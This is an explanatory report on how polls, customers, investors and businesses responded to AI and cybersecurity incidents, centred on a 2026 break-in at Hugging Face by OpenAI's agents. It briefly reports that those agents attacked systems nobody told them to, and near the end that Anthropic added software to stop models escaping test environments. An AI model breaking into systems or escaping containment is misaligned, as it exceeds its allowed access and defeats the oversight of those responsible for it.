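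None of these answers became more negative. Quinnipiac describes its two-point fall as "little changed", which is the right reading. Each poll surveys a small sample of people, so two polls would often differ by that much even if nobody had changed their mind.

For a simple random sample of *n* people, the standard error of a share *p* is √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*). With 1,400 people and answers near 50%, that is √(0.25/1,400), or about 1.34 percentage points. When two such polls are independent, the squares of their standard errors add, so the standard error of the difference between them is √(1.34² + 1.34²), or about 1.89 points. Multiplying by 1.96 gives a 95% margin of error of 3.7 points. If opinion had not changed, 19 out of 20 such pairs of polls would differ by less than that.

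Real polls are less precise than simple random samples. Pollsters give extra weight to the people they reach in groups that answer the phone less often, so the result depends more heavily on fewer people. Quinnipiac reached 1,397 people in March. A simple random sample of that size would have a margin of error of 2.6 points, but Quinnipiac reported 3.3 after allowing for weighting. If September's margin was the same, a change between the two polls has to exceed √2 × 3.3, or about 4.7 points, to stand out from sampling error. The measured two-point fall is therefore compatible with a true change anywhere from a fall of nearly seven points to a rise of nearly three.

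In polls around the Three Mile Island accident, support for building more nuclear plants dropped by 11 points in two months. If the share of people expecting harm from AI had risen that much and stayed up, Quinnipiac would almost certainly have detected it.

The only change in the table that looks larger than chance is the rise in trust from 7% to 11%. The sampling error for this pair is about 2.7 points, smaller than for shares nearer 50%. The questions appear to be the same, but the rise is weak evidence that the break-in made people trust AI more. When many answers are compared, a few will show large changes by chance, and distrust, the more common answer, barely moved.

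YouGov's second poll also came a month too early to capture reactions to the late-August disclosures. Quinnipiac's September poll came after them, but by then concern could have risen for other reasons, such as warnings from industry figures. The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026) reported on September 16 that, after those warnings, about two-thirds of Americans saw at least a moderate risk.

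Some September evidence suggests that concern rose. In YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026), based on interviews from September 18 to 21, 53% of Democrats, 45% of independents and 29% of Republicans called the risks of AI very serious. This needn't contradict Quinnipiac's stable result, which concerns the harm people expect in their day-to-day lives and doesn't cover every kind of worry about AI.

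### What Americans thought by autumn

Most of the striking poll results from autumn 2026 have no earlier results to compare with. In Quinnipiac's September poll, 74% of respondents had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies, and only 3% had a lot. Eighty-six percent supported requiring AI companies to meet independent safety standards, even if this slowed development, and 9% were opposed. Thirty percent wanted companies to stop building powerful systems until someone could evaluate their safety, and 47% wanted them to slow down.

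Other pollsters found similar views. *Will AI harm humans?* (CBS News, 2026) reports that most Americans worried that AI models would act on their own to harm people, and that they wanted to slow development but not stop it. In an October poll by the AP-NORC Center, 64% thought AI was developing too fast (Bull, 2026, *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*). This is close to the 63% and 65% that YouGov found in summer, though small differences in wording or method could hide or create a change of a few points.

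Such figures, especially the 74%, don't show that the break-in changed opinion. Quinnipiac's March release has no figure for trust in AI leaders, so the share could have been 60% in the spring or already 74%. The polls also don't show that concern fell by seven points between March and September, because the questions were different. In March, 80% of Americans told Quinnipiac that they were concerned about AI, while in September 73% were concerned that future AI systems could threaten human survival, which is a much more specific fear.

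Without a baseline, we also can't tell whether the break-in hurt trust in AI more than trust in the people who run OpenAI. Johannes Klingebiel, a media researcher quoted in Straight Arrow's *Publicity stunt or Mea Culpa?*, thought that talk of AI "going rogue" moved the blame from the company's experiment to the model. If readers accepted that account, trust in AI should have fallen more, but pollsters would have needed to ask about both kinds of trust before July to find out. In Quinnipiac's September poll, 52% said they worried more about people using AI to do harm, and 33% said they worried more about autonomous agents. This is only a hint that people still had humans in mind, even after two months of news about agents that nobody had told to attack anything.

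### How a stable average can hide an effect

The break-in could have affected many people without moving the averages, partly because opinion was already so negative. In March, 55% of Americans already expected AI to do more harm than good, so only 45% could switch to that answer. A rise of 4.7 points would have required more than a tenth of them to do so. There was even less room for change on trusting AI with ethical decisions, since 75% already said no in June. Someone who already expected AI to do harm might have felt vindicated by the news in July but would have given the same answer.

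Many people may also have missed the story. No published poll seems to have asked Americans whether they had heard of the Hugging Face break-in. The closest is Annenberg's question about how much people had heard, read or seen about AI in general. In June and July, 43% said a great deal or a lot, compared with 45% in the spring, and about a quarter said a little or nothing. If 30% of adults followed the break-in, and the share expecting harm rose by ten points among them, the national figure would rise by three points, which is probably too small a change to detect by comparing two Quinnipiac polls.

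Asking people whether they had heard of the break-in would help, but it wouldn't be enough to show whether the news changed their opinions, because people who follow AI news differ from those who don't. In Quinnipiac's March poll, half of those who said they knew a great deal about AI were very concerned about it, compared with 31% of those who said they knew hardly anything. A pollster who asked only in September would find more concern among people who knew of the break-in even if the news had changed nobody's mind. It would be better to poll the same people again, as Annenberg does, and see whether those who heard the news changed their answers more than those who didn't. Asking about the break-in last would keep the reminder from influencing the other answers.

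An average can also stay flat while groups move in opposite directions. In Pew's surveys, the share of adults more concerned than excited about AI barely changed between 2024 and 2026, from 51% to 52%, but it rose from 39% to 55% among adults under 30 and fell from 56% to 47% among those aged 50 to 64. In the Rutgers survey, shifts by party nearly offset each other. From late 2024 to summer 2026, the share with confidence in AI to act in the public interest fell from 56% to 44% among Democrats and rose from 45% to 56% among Republicans. The presidency passed from a Democrat to a Republican in between, which may explain these shifts better than anything an AI system did.

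Liberals have become more worried about severe AI risks, while conservatives' views have barely changed. YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* reports that 42% of liberals and 45% of conservatives had that worry in 2023, compared with 61% of liberals and 44% of conservatives by September 2026. These changes happened over years, so they don't show that people split over the July break-in, but they do show why a pollster looking for its effects should publish results by age and party as well as the total.

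Even within a group, a steady average can hide a lot of individual change. Annenberg compared each person's two answers about AI's future effect on the country and found a correlation of 0.64, where 1 would mean that people kept the same relative positions. Some of the change is noise, since people who haven't thought much about a subject may answer differently on another day.

Finally, people may feel more strongly without changing sides. Asking people only whether AI will do more harm or more good doesn't distinguish mild pessimism from alarm. Gallup found that the share of adults under 30 with no trust at all in businesses to use AI responsibly rose from 29% in 2025 to 41% in 2026. Among all adults, the share with at least some trust fell only from 31% to 27%.

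The clearest sign of stronger feeling is in the Rutgers survey, where the share of Americans who described themselves as angry about AI rose from 19% in late 2024 to 30% in summer 2026. Half described themselves as worried. The two totals don't show when the increase in anger happened. The earlier survey took place about 20 months before the break-in, and 16 of the later survey's 28 interview days came before OpenAI's admission. The respondents also came from a non-random online panel, so the usual margins of error don't strictly apply.

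The researchers could get closer to an answer by using their existing data to compare people who responded before July 21 with people who responded afterward. With 5,154 respondents, a jump in anger of five or six points should be visible if enough people answered on each side of the date. The researchers would have to check that the late respondents were similar to the early ones, because survey companies filling quotas often spend the last days recruiting from groups they are short of.

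### Britain

The British polls also predate the Hugging Face break-in, so they can't measure its effect on opinion. In December 2025, 75% of Britons told YouGov they were concerned that AI could eventually threaten humanity. From June 3 to 28, 2026, Britain's Office for National Statistics asked people how AI might affect them for the worse, and 63% included a greater chance of cybercrime (ONS, 2026). A majority therefore already linked AI with cybercrime.

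British enthusiasm has declined too. Ipsos' *The British reserve* (2026) found that 29% of Britons were excited by products and services that use AI, down eight points from 2025, while 62% were nervous about them. The average across 32 countries was 51% excited and 50% nervous. Ipsos suggests that Britons may think AI isn't living up to the hype, which is a complaint about weak products rather than dangerous ones.

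In September 2026, YouGov's *Britons are increasingly worried about the impact of AI* reported rising concern after a week of public warnings about AI. As in the United States, the warnings followed two months of news about OpenAI's agents, and a single national figure can't separate the effect of the warnings from the effect of the news.

Australia would be a better place to look, because the Medicare break-in, which became public in September, involved a service most Australians use. A pollster who had asked Australians about AI in August could repeat the questions and compare people who had heard the news with those who hadn't.

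## What data-breach news did to customers and share prices

Data breaches, in which outsiders get hold of a company's customer data, offer better evidence than polls of what people do after bad news about security, since even a well-timed poll shows only what people say. Breaches have made headlines for two decades, and US states require companies to notify the people whose data they lose, so researchers can usually find out when the news broke. They can then use sales records and share prices to see how customers and investors behaved.

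### What customers did

A breach's effect on customer spending is hard to measure because spending also changes with the seasons. Janakiraman, Lim and Rishika (2018), in *The effect of a data breach announcement on customer behavior*, studied a retailer where hackers had taken only some customers' data, so they could compare those customers with the rest. They used difference-in-differences, which compares how much each group's spending changed. For example, if customers whose data leaked cut their monthly spending from $100 to $85 after the announcement, while other customers went from $100 to $95 because the holidays were over, the breach would account for $10 of the $15 fall.

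The customers whose data leaked spent significantly less. But they moved some of their shopping to the retailer's other sales channels, which the hackers hadn't reached, and the most regular customers cut back less than the rest. In *Sound and Fury, Signifying Nothing?*, Hydari, Liang and Telang (2024) review earlier research and point out that the effect faded with time.

This comparison measures the effect of having your own data exposed, not the effect of hearing about a breach. Customers whose data wasn't exposed could read the same announcement, and if it put them off too, the method would have subtracted their reaction along with the seasonal fall.

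*When the Data Are Out* (Turjeman and Feinberg, 2024) examines a breach at a dating site for people seeking extramarital affairs. Hackers took every member's data, so there was no unharmed group to compare with. Turjeman and Feinberg instead compared members with people who had joined earlier, to account for how a member's activity changes over time. After the breach became public, members were less likely to search the site or send messages, and much more likely to delete their photos. By the third week, their behavior showed signs of returning to normal.

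Michigan News' *Data breaches* (2019) reports that an earlier version of the research covered 43,000 paying male members in the United States, and calls the average fall in activity "surprisingly modest". Such a small fall after so embarrassing a breach is some evidence that people stay, but members could not get their data back from the hackers by leaving. Someone who fears what an AI agent might do next has more to gain from leaving.

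Other breaches also had brief effects. *Transient Customer Response to Data Breaches of Their Information* (2024) reports that after a breach at an Indian food delivery platform, digital payments fell by 9% relative to cash. The gap disappeared within three months, and the numbers of customers joining and leaving changed only slightly and briefly. Breaches at a bank and an online grocer had even smaller effects. Molitor reports in *Customer Responses and Economic Consequences of Data Breach Announcements* that a breach of more than 380 million customer records reduced a hospitality company's revenue for about two months.

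Hydari and colleagues tested whether customers switched to a competitor after a data breach. In September 2014, news broke that hackers had stolen card details from Home Depot, the largest US home improvement chain. The company later put the number of cards at 56 million. Of the 302 Home Depot stores in the study, 188 had a branch of the rival chain Lowe's within three miles. If customers had switched to Lowe's, sales at those stores should have fallen relative to the other 114. Hydari and colleagues found no such fall over the eleven weeks from the disclosure, and changing the three-mile limit made no difference.

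Their estimate for sales is imprecise, with a 95% confidence interval from a fall of about 16% to a rise of about 19%, so it could have missed a loss as large as the one in India. The estimate for store visits is more precise and makes a relative fall of more than about 5% unlikely. But neither estimate would show a loss that was the same at both groups of stores, for example if people everywhere put off buying a new kitchen.

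Company accounts suggest a longer effect than these studies do. *Economic and Financial Consequences of Corporate Cyberattacks* (2018), a summary from the US National Bureau of Economic Research, reports that annual sales growth dropped by 3.2 percentage points after a breach of customers' personal data. Sales that would have grown by 8%, for example, would have grown by 4.8% instead. Lost customers may be only part of the reason, since an attack can also interrupt a company's operations. Still, the result suggests that a recovery at one delivery platform or dating site may not be typical of all companies.

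*Consumer Attitudes Toward Data Breach Notifications and Loss of Personal Information* (Ablon, Heaton and colleagues, 2016) reports a survey of American adults conducted for the research organization RAND in spring 2015. Of the 998 people who remembered ever receiving a breach notice, 11% said they had stopped dealing with the company after the most recent one, 23% gave it less business, 65% made no change, and 1% gave it more. Most were also highly satisfied with how the company had responded. These answers depend on memory, and someone who left a company and later returned may still say they stopped dealing with it.

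People predict a stronger reaction to a hypothetical breach than they report after a real one. *Many Americans Say They Will Avoid Breached Retailers, Study Shows* (Lemos, 2014) describes an October 2014 phone survey of 865 Americans in which 45% said they would definitely or probably avoid a breached retailer that holiday season. Avoiding a shop for one season is closer to cutting back than to leaving for good, so the closer comparison is the 34% of RAND's respondents who had done either. Comparing the 45% with just the 11% who had left makes the gap look like another case of the privacy paradox.

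### How an event study works

Share prices can react before sales figures appear, because investors try to anticipate lost customers, repair costs and lawsuits. Researchers measure this reaction with an event study, which compares the price after the news with the price they would expect without it.

Researchers first find the day when investors learned of the event, then use earlier prices to estimate how the share normally moves with the stock market. *The Dynamics of Stock Market Responses Following the Cyber-Attacks News* (Muktadir-Al-Mukit and Ali, 2025) used 250 trading days ending 50 days before the news, so that the event could not distort the estimate. The simplest version produces two numbers. Beta (*β*) is the percentage the share tends to move when the market moves by 1%, and alpha (*α*) is the share's average daily return when the market doesn't move.

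The abnormal return on a given day is the actual return minus the expected one:

*AR* = *R* − (*α* + *β* × *R*ₘ)

Here *R* is the return on the share and *R*ₘ the return on the market. Suppose a share with an alpha of 0 and a beta of 1.2 falls by 3% on a day when the market falls by 1%. Its expected return is 0 + 1.2 × (−1%) = −1.2%. Its abnormal return is −3% − (−1.2%) = −1.8%, which is the part of the fall that the market's movement doesn't explain.

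News may leak early, or investors may take time to react to it, so researchers usually add up the abnormal returns over several days. If the market rises by 0.5% the next day and the share rises by 1% when its expected rise was 0.6%, the second abnormal return is 1% − 0.6% = 0.4%. Adding this to the first day's −1.8% gives a cumulative abnormal return of −1.4%.

A company's share price can move for many reasons, so the last step is to average over many events and divide the average by its standard error. The result is the *t*-statistic. If the events had no effect, a large sample would give a value beyond about 2 in either direction only about one time in twenty.

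The formula removes market-wide movements but not the effect of other news about the same company. In Meta's case, it could not have separated the effect of the Instagram hijackings from that of investors' worries about spending. Muktadir-Al-Mukit and Ali therefore left out cyberattacks that coincided with other financial news, which is possible in a study of hundreds of events but not in a study of one.

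### Why the estimates conflict

Muktadir-Al-Mukit and Ali studied 776 news reports of cyberattacks on US-listed companies between 2012 and 2022. *Prioritizing Investments in Cybersecurity* (Celeny, Maréchal and colleagues, 2024) examined 167 incidents at 73 companies over the same years. Both studies adjusted for overall market movements and for differences in performance between large and small companies' shares. *Market Reactions to Material Cybersecurity Incidents* (Block, 2025) used 54 reports that 36 companies had filed with the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the stock market regulator.

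| Study | Period measured | Average return |
|---|---|---|
| Muktadir-Al-Mukit and Ali | Day of the news | −0.15% |
| Muktadir-Al-Mukit and Ali | Three days around the news | −0.30% |
| Celeny and colleagues | Three days around the news | −0.74% |
| Block | Day before the filing to five trading days after | −3.07%, not adjusted for the market |

Muktadir-Al-Mukit and Ali calculated an average loss of $309 million on the day of the news by multiplying 0.15% by the companies' average market value of $206 billion. This method gives the right answer only if large and small companies lose similar percentages. If a $400 billion company's shares don't move and a $1 billion company's shares fall by 0.3%, the average fall is 0.15% and the average value is $200.5 billion. The same calculation then gives a loss of about $301 million per company, although the two companies together lost $3 million.

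When a widely read news outlet covered the attack, smaller companies' shares fell by 0.79% over three days, compared with 0.06% for larger companies. The $309 million figure is therefore probably much too high. The average loss was no longer statistically significant over longer periods. Over eleven days it was 0.39%, with a *t*-statistic of −1.52. That doesn't prove that prices recovered, because longer periods also include more unrelated price movements.

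Celeny and colleagues calculated a much larger total of $277 billion in lost market value over the whole period. With standard methods, the price falls looked statistically significant or close to it, but after they corrected for two biases, the average effect was no longer distinguishable from chance.

One of these biases is event-induced variance. After news of an attack, some shares fall sharply, while others rise because investors had feared worse. If researchers use the variation on ordinary days to judge the average return, the average looks more precise than it is. Suppose the shares of 100 companies fall by an average of 0.6%. If individual returns usually have a standard deviation of 2%, the standard error of the average is 2% ÷ √100 = 0.2%, and the *t*-statistic is −3. But if the standard deviation rises to 5% after an attack is reported, the standard error is 0.5% and the *t*-statistic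 is only −1.2.

The other bias, cross-correlation, arises when shares move together for reasons that the expected returns don't capture. If investors sell technology shares generally, shares in ten technology companies may all fall on the same day. Counting them as ten independent pieces of evidence makes the result look more certain than it is. When *n* shares have an average correlation of *r*, the standard error grows by a factor of √(1 + (*n* − 1)*r*). Celeny and colleagues found an average correlation of only 0.012, but with 100 shares this still makes the standard error about 1.5 times as large. In the example, the *t*-statistic would shrink from −1.2 to about −0.8.

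For a set of 126 incidents, correcting for cross-correlation changed the *t*-statistic from −2.58 to −2.10. Correcting for event-induced variance as well brought it to −1.23. The correlation adjustment matters most when events fall on the same day, so it may be too cautious for incidents spread over about ten years. That concern doesn't apply to the variance correction, which accounted for the larger part of the change.

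The corrections make the estimate of the average fall less certain but don't change its size, so the $277 billion loss and the lack of a significant effect describe the same price movements. The lack of significance doesn't show that cyberattacks cost investors nothing, only that chance can't be ruled out as the cause of the average loss. Muktadir-Al-Mukit and Ali's three-day result has a *t*-statistic of −2.22, so a fairly small increase in its standard error would make it non-significant too.

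Studies that combine all types of attack may miss a real effect of some types. Celeny and colleagues found that shares fell by about 1.3% after data breaches, an average loss of $1.9 billion per incident, although the median was $105 million. They tested ten types of incident, so one could easily have stood out by chance. But the 1.3% fall is more believable because it is close to the 1.1% that NBER reports for breaches of personal data.

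Block's much larger figure comes from incidents reported to the SEC, which since 2023 has required listed companies to disclose "material" cybersecurity incidents, meaning those a reasonable investor would consider important. That leaves out the minor attacks that lower the averages in the other studies. Block also used the raw change in share price, so a week when the whole market fell would count as an effect of the filing. Fifteen of the companies filed more than one report, so the 54 filings are less informative than 54 separate cases would be.

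Almost all of the fall was at companies worth less than $2 billion, whose shares dropped by 7.49% on average. Shares in larger companies rose by 0.43%. But Block classified companies by their market value when the data were collected in 2025, not before the incident. A company could therefore count as small because its shares had collapsed after an attack, which would exaggerate the contrast. But Muktadir-Al-Mukit and Ali also found larger falls at smaller companies, so the difference is probably not just due to misclassification.

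### The 21% loss at five financial firms

*How artificial intelligence incidents affect banks and financial services firms?* (Durongkadej, Hu and Wang, 2024) reports that five US banks and financial services companies had an average cumulative abnormal return of −21.04% after AI incidents. This estimated loss is far larger than any of those above, and about 70 times the three-day loss in the study of 776 cyberattack reports.

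With only five companies, one very large loss can dominate the average. If one company's shares fell by 80% and the other four fell by 6.3% each, the average loss would be 21.04%, although no company lost close to that much. The 95% confidence interval would run from a loss of about 62% to a gain of about 20%. The real returns may have been more alike, but even five similar falls would be weak evidence about the next company unless the five were typical.

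Recorded AI incidents may be skewed toward companies whose share prices fell, because a collapsing share price attracts reporters and makes an incident more likely to be recorded. An AI incident at a financial company may also involve a lending or trading model that loses a lot of money. Investors would then be reacting to the loss, as they would if a human trader had caused it, and the fall in share price would be weak evidence about trust in AI.

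Durongkadej and colleagues also found that companies with AI incidents had a higher risk of bankruptcy and lower operating cash flow than companies without them. The incidents may have weakened these companies, but companies already in trouble may also have taken more risks with AI or spent less on checking it. Shares across the financial industry fell by 0.13% over three days. This industry-wide fall is a better guide to whether investors blamed AI in general, and it suggests they hardly did.

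### Where breaches differ from AI incidents

Customers deciding whether to stay with a company after a data breach are often the ones whose information leaked. Janakiraman and colleagues attributed customers' behavior to a sense of being exposed. If even customers whose data was stolen return within weeks or months, ChatGPT users who only read about the Hugging Face break-in should react less. The Medicare and Instagram incidents are closer to ordinary breaches because people had their own records or accounts on those services.

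Customers' reactions also depend on whether they can leave. In RAND's survey, 27% of people whose health information was breached left the company or gave it less business, compared with 37% of those whose credit card information was breached. Finding another shop is easier than finding another doctor, and people whose data leaked from a government agency may have no alternative. Ablon and colleagues add that switching banks means giving another company the same personal information, with no good way to tell whether it is safer.

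When customers stay after a breach, that is weak evidence that they trust the company. Walton College's *Understanding Short-Term Shock and Long-Term Recovery After Data Breaches* covers the Cambridge Analytica affair, in which a political consultancy obtained Facebook users' data without their permission. The victims reacted more strongly than other users at first but later behaved much like them, perhaps because leaving Facebook meant losing touch with people there. Someone who uses a chatbot for occasional questions can switch more easily, but a company that has built its software around one developer's models may find switching as hard as changing banks.

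A breach usually leads customers to blame the company that lost the data. Home Depot's customers, for example, could avoid the store and buy their tools elsewhere. In the experiments on algorithmic failures, however, people extended their judgment of one algorithm to others, which could make them avoid a whole technology. The Indian food delivery breach is the closest parallel among the customer studies, because people cut back on digital payments but few left the platform. If that reaction was typical, though, distrust of a technology can fade as quickly as distrust of a company.

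AI incidents may also cause more alarm than data breaches because they are newer. By 2015, about a quarter of American adults remembered receiving a breach notice in the previous year, and half of those had received more than one. In Muktadir-Al-Mukit and Ali's study, shares fell by 0.79% over three days after a company's first reported attack but by only 0.14% after later ones. The difference is slightly too small to rule out chance. If it is real, the first break-ins by AI agents could have a larger effect than the average data breach, and later ones a smaller one.

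An event study needs a share price, and neither OpenAI nor Hugging Face had publicly traded shares in July 2026. The shares of a listed investor are a poor substitute. If a stake in a private AI company makes up 5% of a listed company's value and an incident cuts the stake's value by 10%, the listed company's shares should fall by only 0.5%, which is hard to distinguish from an ordinary day's movement. Customers can still leave a private company, but outsiders would need its usage records or sales figures to find out.

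## Do people and firms use AI less after incidents?

AI companies publish few of their usage records, but pollsters, the US Census Bureau and a payments company all measured AI use before and after July 2026. All of them found higher use after the Hugging Face break-in than before it. But use was already growing, so news of the break-in could have slowed the growth without reversing it.

### Use by individuals

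Gallup regularly asks American employees how often they use AI at work. It surveys more than 20,000 people at a time, so it can detect smaller changes than an ordinary opinion poll. Kemp's *AI Use at Work Rises* gives the figures for August 2025, and Kemp's *Rising AI Adoption Spurs Workforce Changes* gives those for February 2026. Gallup has since published results for August 2026, its first after the break-in.

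| Use of AI at work | August 2025 | February 2026 | August 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A few times a year or more | 45% | 50% | 53% |
| A few times a week or more | 23% | 28% | 32% |
| Daily | 10% | 13% | 16% |

The share using AI at least a few times a year grew by five points in the first six months and three in the next six. Part of that two-point slowdown may be chance. If each survey had about 23,000 respondents, a figure near 50% has a standard error of about 0.33 points. The slowdown is the second change minus the first, which counts the February figure twice, so its standard error is 0.33 × √(1 + 4 + 1), or about 0.8 points. That gives a 95% margin of error of about 1.6 points, and weighting would make it larger. Daily use grew by three points in both periods.

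Daily use is also a better measure of a reaction to news than yearly use, because someone who gave up AI on July 22 would still count as a yearly user for months. But Gallup may have collected even the daily figure too early. It interviewed people from August 5 to 19 in 2025, and on the same schedule in 2026 it would have finished a week before the METR report came out.

The best baseline for use outside work is Elon University's survey of 1,505 adults. *Human Purpose in Peril* (Rainie and Anderson, 2026) reports that 65% had used a chatbot or similar tool in the past week, up from 52% in early 2025. It was published in September, but the interviews took place from May 14 to 18, before the break-in. The share had been growing by a little under a point a month. At that rate, it would reach about 70% by November. A much lower figure in the next survey would suggest that something had slowed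 the growth.

The Elon survey also found that 51% of users had abandoned a particular chatbot because it performed badly or gave inaccurate answers, so people do leave AI products over errors they have seen themselves. Many also have an alternative, since 41% of adults had used at least two chatbots that week.

App data could show whether people left ChatGPT for its rivals after the July break-in, but ChatGPT had been losing market share since January. In mid-June, *ChatGPT market share falls below 50% for first time* (Hale, 2026) reported the drop. The analytics company Sensor Tower put ChatGPT's share at 46.4% by the end of May, according to *数据机构：ChatGPT全球市场份额首次跌破50%* (IT之家, 2026), an article on a Chinese technology site. ChatGPT still had more than 1.1 billion monthly users. A chart that began in July might make the earlier decline look like a result of the break-in.

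Comparisons that run into autumn 2026 are also hard to interpret because several companies launched personal agents that can send email or buy things through accounts the user connects. These products probably increased total use, whatever people thought of OpenAI's agents. A more informative measure would be how many users gave an agent access to their email or bank account, and how many later withdrew it.

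### The trend among firms

Every two weeks, the US Census Bureau asks businesses whether they used AI in the previous two weeks. Willison (2026), in *The U.S. Census Bureau and “Super Intelligence”*, explains that each survey goes to 200,000 businesses out of 1.2 million, and that each business answers once every twelve weeks. Surveys twelve weeks apart should therefore reach the same businesses. Kent Applied's *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks* reproduces the national figures, which allow this comparison for the group surveyed just before the news broke:

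| Two weeks ending | Share using AI | Change in points |
|---|---|---|
| January 25, 2026 | 18.9% | |
| April 19, 2026 | 19.8% | +0.9 |
| July 12, 2026 | 21.5% | +1.7 |
| October 4, 2026 | 24.6% | +3.1 |

Growth was fastest in the twelve weeks that included OpenAI's admission, the METR report and the first news of the Medicare break-in. If these events deterred some firms, other factors more than offset the effect.

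The figure in the next survey was 24.2%, down 0.4 points. The Census Bureau had just changed the question, so the drop may not reflect the September disclosures. Because of an executive order, the bureau now asks whether a business uses "Super Intelligence or SI", with a note that this was formerly called AI. Two weeks later, the figure was 25.0%. The bureau had made a bigger change in November 2025, when it began asking about AI use in any business function, not only in producing goods or services. Figures from before then are much lower and aren't comparable.

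The survey also records firms' plans to use AI. A working paper from the US Bureau of Economic Analysis, summarized by TechInformed, compares these plans with actual use six months later. In 2023 firms expected the share using AI to grow by more than a quarter in six months, but it grew by 14%. Their expectations were much more accurate by late 2025, when a little over 20% expected to be using AI within six months and just over 21% were. The Federal Reserve (2026) found a similarly close match between plans and use for the first half of 2025.

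Firms' forecasts had become accurate, so their plans from before the break-in are a useful benchmark. In surveys from December 2025 to May 2026, 20% to 23% of firms expected to be using AI within six months, according to the U.S. Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026). By early October, 24.6% were using it, more than any of those surveys had forecast.

Payment data give a less clear result. Ramp, which sells corporate cards and expense software, tracks the share of its American business customers that pay for AI. That share rose from just over 50% in March to nearly 56% in July (Kitson 2026, *OpenAI regains ground in the corporate AI market*), but was only 56.8% by October (Kharazian 2026, *New Fronts in the AI Trade Part 1*). Growth slowed sharply after July, as people who expect incidents to reduce adoption would predict.

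But Ramp's customers are often technology companies, and many of those that wanted AI already had it by July. The Census figures cover the whole economy and show growth speeding up over the same months. Ramp's index is also based only on payments, so it leaves out free tools and AI features in other software (FRED Blog, *Which businesses are using AI technology?*, 2026). A firm that cut its AI budget by 90% would still count as a paying customer.

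If the break-in had driven firms away from OpenAI in particular, OpenAI's share of Ramp's customers should have fallen relative to Anthropic's. Ramp published the June figures in *Our latest data on China vs. the American AI Labs*, the July figures in *Cracks in the AI Thesis* and the August figures in *Cracks in the AI Thesis Part 2*. The October figures come from Kharazian.

| Month in 2026 | Firms paying OpenAI | Firms paying Anthropic | Anthropic's lead in points |
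|---|---|---|---|
| June | 39.5% | 42.4% | 2.9 |
| July | 39.7% | 43.5% | 3.8 |
| August | 39.8% | 43.8% | 4.0 |
| October | 40.6% | 44.8% | 4.2 |

Anthropic's lead grew by 1.5 points in June, before anyone knew of the break-in, then by 0.9 points in July and only 0.4 over the next three months. Firms did not visibly leave OpenAI. However, Anthropic is an imperfect comparison because it had disclosed break-ins of its own. Its new Fable model was also expensive, and some customers objected that Anthropic would keep their data for 30 days. Kitson says firms regularly change suppliers when a better model comes out.

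### Samsung's ban on ChatGPT

Two earlier cases show more clearly what organizations do when they decide an AI product is unsafe. In spring 2023 Samsung Electronics let employees in its chip division use ChatGPT. Within about three weeks, according to Korean press reports, employees had given it confidential information three times. One pasted in source code to find a bug, another pasted in code for detecting faulty equipment, and a third entered a meeting transcript to get minutes. The text went to OpenAI's servers, and Samsung could not easily retrieve or delete it.

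Samsung first limited the length of prompts. In early May, Bloomberg reported on a memo that barred staff from using generative AI on company devices and internal networks. Employees could still use ChatGPT on their own devices if they kept company information out of it. Samsung called the restriction temporary and said it was working on a safer way to use such tools.

In November 2023 Samsung presented its own replacement, an AI model called Gauss, which its employees were already using. A year later the company said that about 60% of the software developers in its consumer electronics division regularly used a coding assistant built on Gauss. In October 2025 Samsung SDS, the group's IT services company, agreed to sell ChatGPT Enterprise, the version for large organizations, to other Korean companies. The group clearly no longer considered the product too dangerous for businesses, but the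 deal doesn't show whether or when Samsung's chip engineers got ChatGPT back.

Samsung banned ChatGPT within weeks of a leak and linked the ban to it, so the cause is unusually clear. A count of ChatGPT users at the company in June 2023 would have shown a collapse, but two years later more employees may have been using AI than before the leak. ChatGPT had worked as intended, and the problem was what employees typed into it, so a private system could solve it. A private system would do less to reassure a firm that feared what an agent might do on its own, and few firms could afford to build one.

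### The restrictions on DeepSeek

DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, released a chatbot in January 2025 that briefly became the most downloaded free app in the United States. Within days, Italy's privacy regulator ordered DeepSeek to stop processing Italians' data. Australia barred its products from federal government devices, and Texas, New York and Virginia barred them from state devices. In mid-February, South Korea's privacy regulator had the company suspend new downloads of the app.

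These governments were mostly responding to the risk that Chinese authorities could demand the data DeepSeek stored in China. Researchers at the security company Wiz had also found a DeepSeek database containing users' chats open to the internet, but nobody is known to have misused it. The case is therefore better evidence of distrust of a supplier than of reactions to an incident.

South Korea's restriction was based on a suspicion and lasted about ten weeks. In April the regulator confirmed that DeepSeek had sent users' data abroad without their consent and had passed their prompts to another Chinese company. Downloads resumed a few days later because DeepSeek had revised its privacy policy. The rules for official devices were open-ended. Virginia's order, for example, was to stay in force until a governor amended or rescinded it.

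In May 2025, Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, told US senators that the company did not allow its employees to use DeepSeek's app. But Microsoft still sold access to DeepSeek's R1 model on its own cloud, as it had since January. DeepSeek had published the model for anyone to run, so Microsoft's customers could use it without sending any data to China.

American use of the DeepSeek app has stayed low. In the Elon survey, 3% of adults had used it in the past week, compared with 43% for ChatGPT. Businesses have shown more interest in running Chinese models themselves or through American providers (Nolan 2026, *Chinese open-source AI is starting to win over U.S. businesses*). As a rough measure of this trend, Ramp counts firms that pay for platforms offering many models, including Chinese ones. Their share of businesses that paid for AI grew from 4.5% in January 2026 to 6.4% in August. In June,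 96% of these firms also paid OpenAI or Anthropic, so Chinese models supplemented American ones rather than replacing them.

### Changing how AI is used

Samsung and Microsoft both restricted which AI employees could use and where their data went, but neither company gave up AI. This supports the weak version of the view that attention fades, in which people and firms change suppliers and settings but keep using AI. It is harder to tell whether firms responded the same way in 2026.

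Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI’s reports on its AI agents’ attack on Hugging Face*, reports that many cybersecurity experts wanted companies to treat agents like employees who might go rogue. A company would limit what each agent can reach, enforce those limits and watch its network for suspicious activity. Companies often ignore such advice, so these recommendations don't show whether companies used AI less.

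No survey seems to have measured what companies did by asking security and technology officers the same questions, before and after July, about the rules in force. Surveys by companies that sell security products are a poor substitute, because the sellers benefit if firms appear worried and ready to spend. The wording of questions also matters, because almost any security officer will agree that the company "plans to strengthen controls" on AI agents, but fewer could show that an agent able to delete files in June had lost that ability by October.

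The clearest documented changes are at AI developers. Kahn reports that Anthropic temporarily paused its riskiest tests and some of its training, strengthened its closed test environments and added software meant to stop models from escaping them. But Anthropic's own models had caused incidents, so it had more reason to act than a bank or a law firm that uses Claude.

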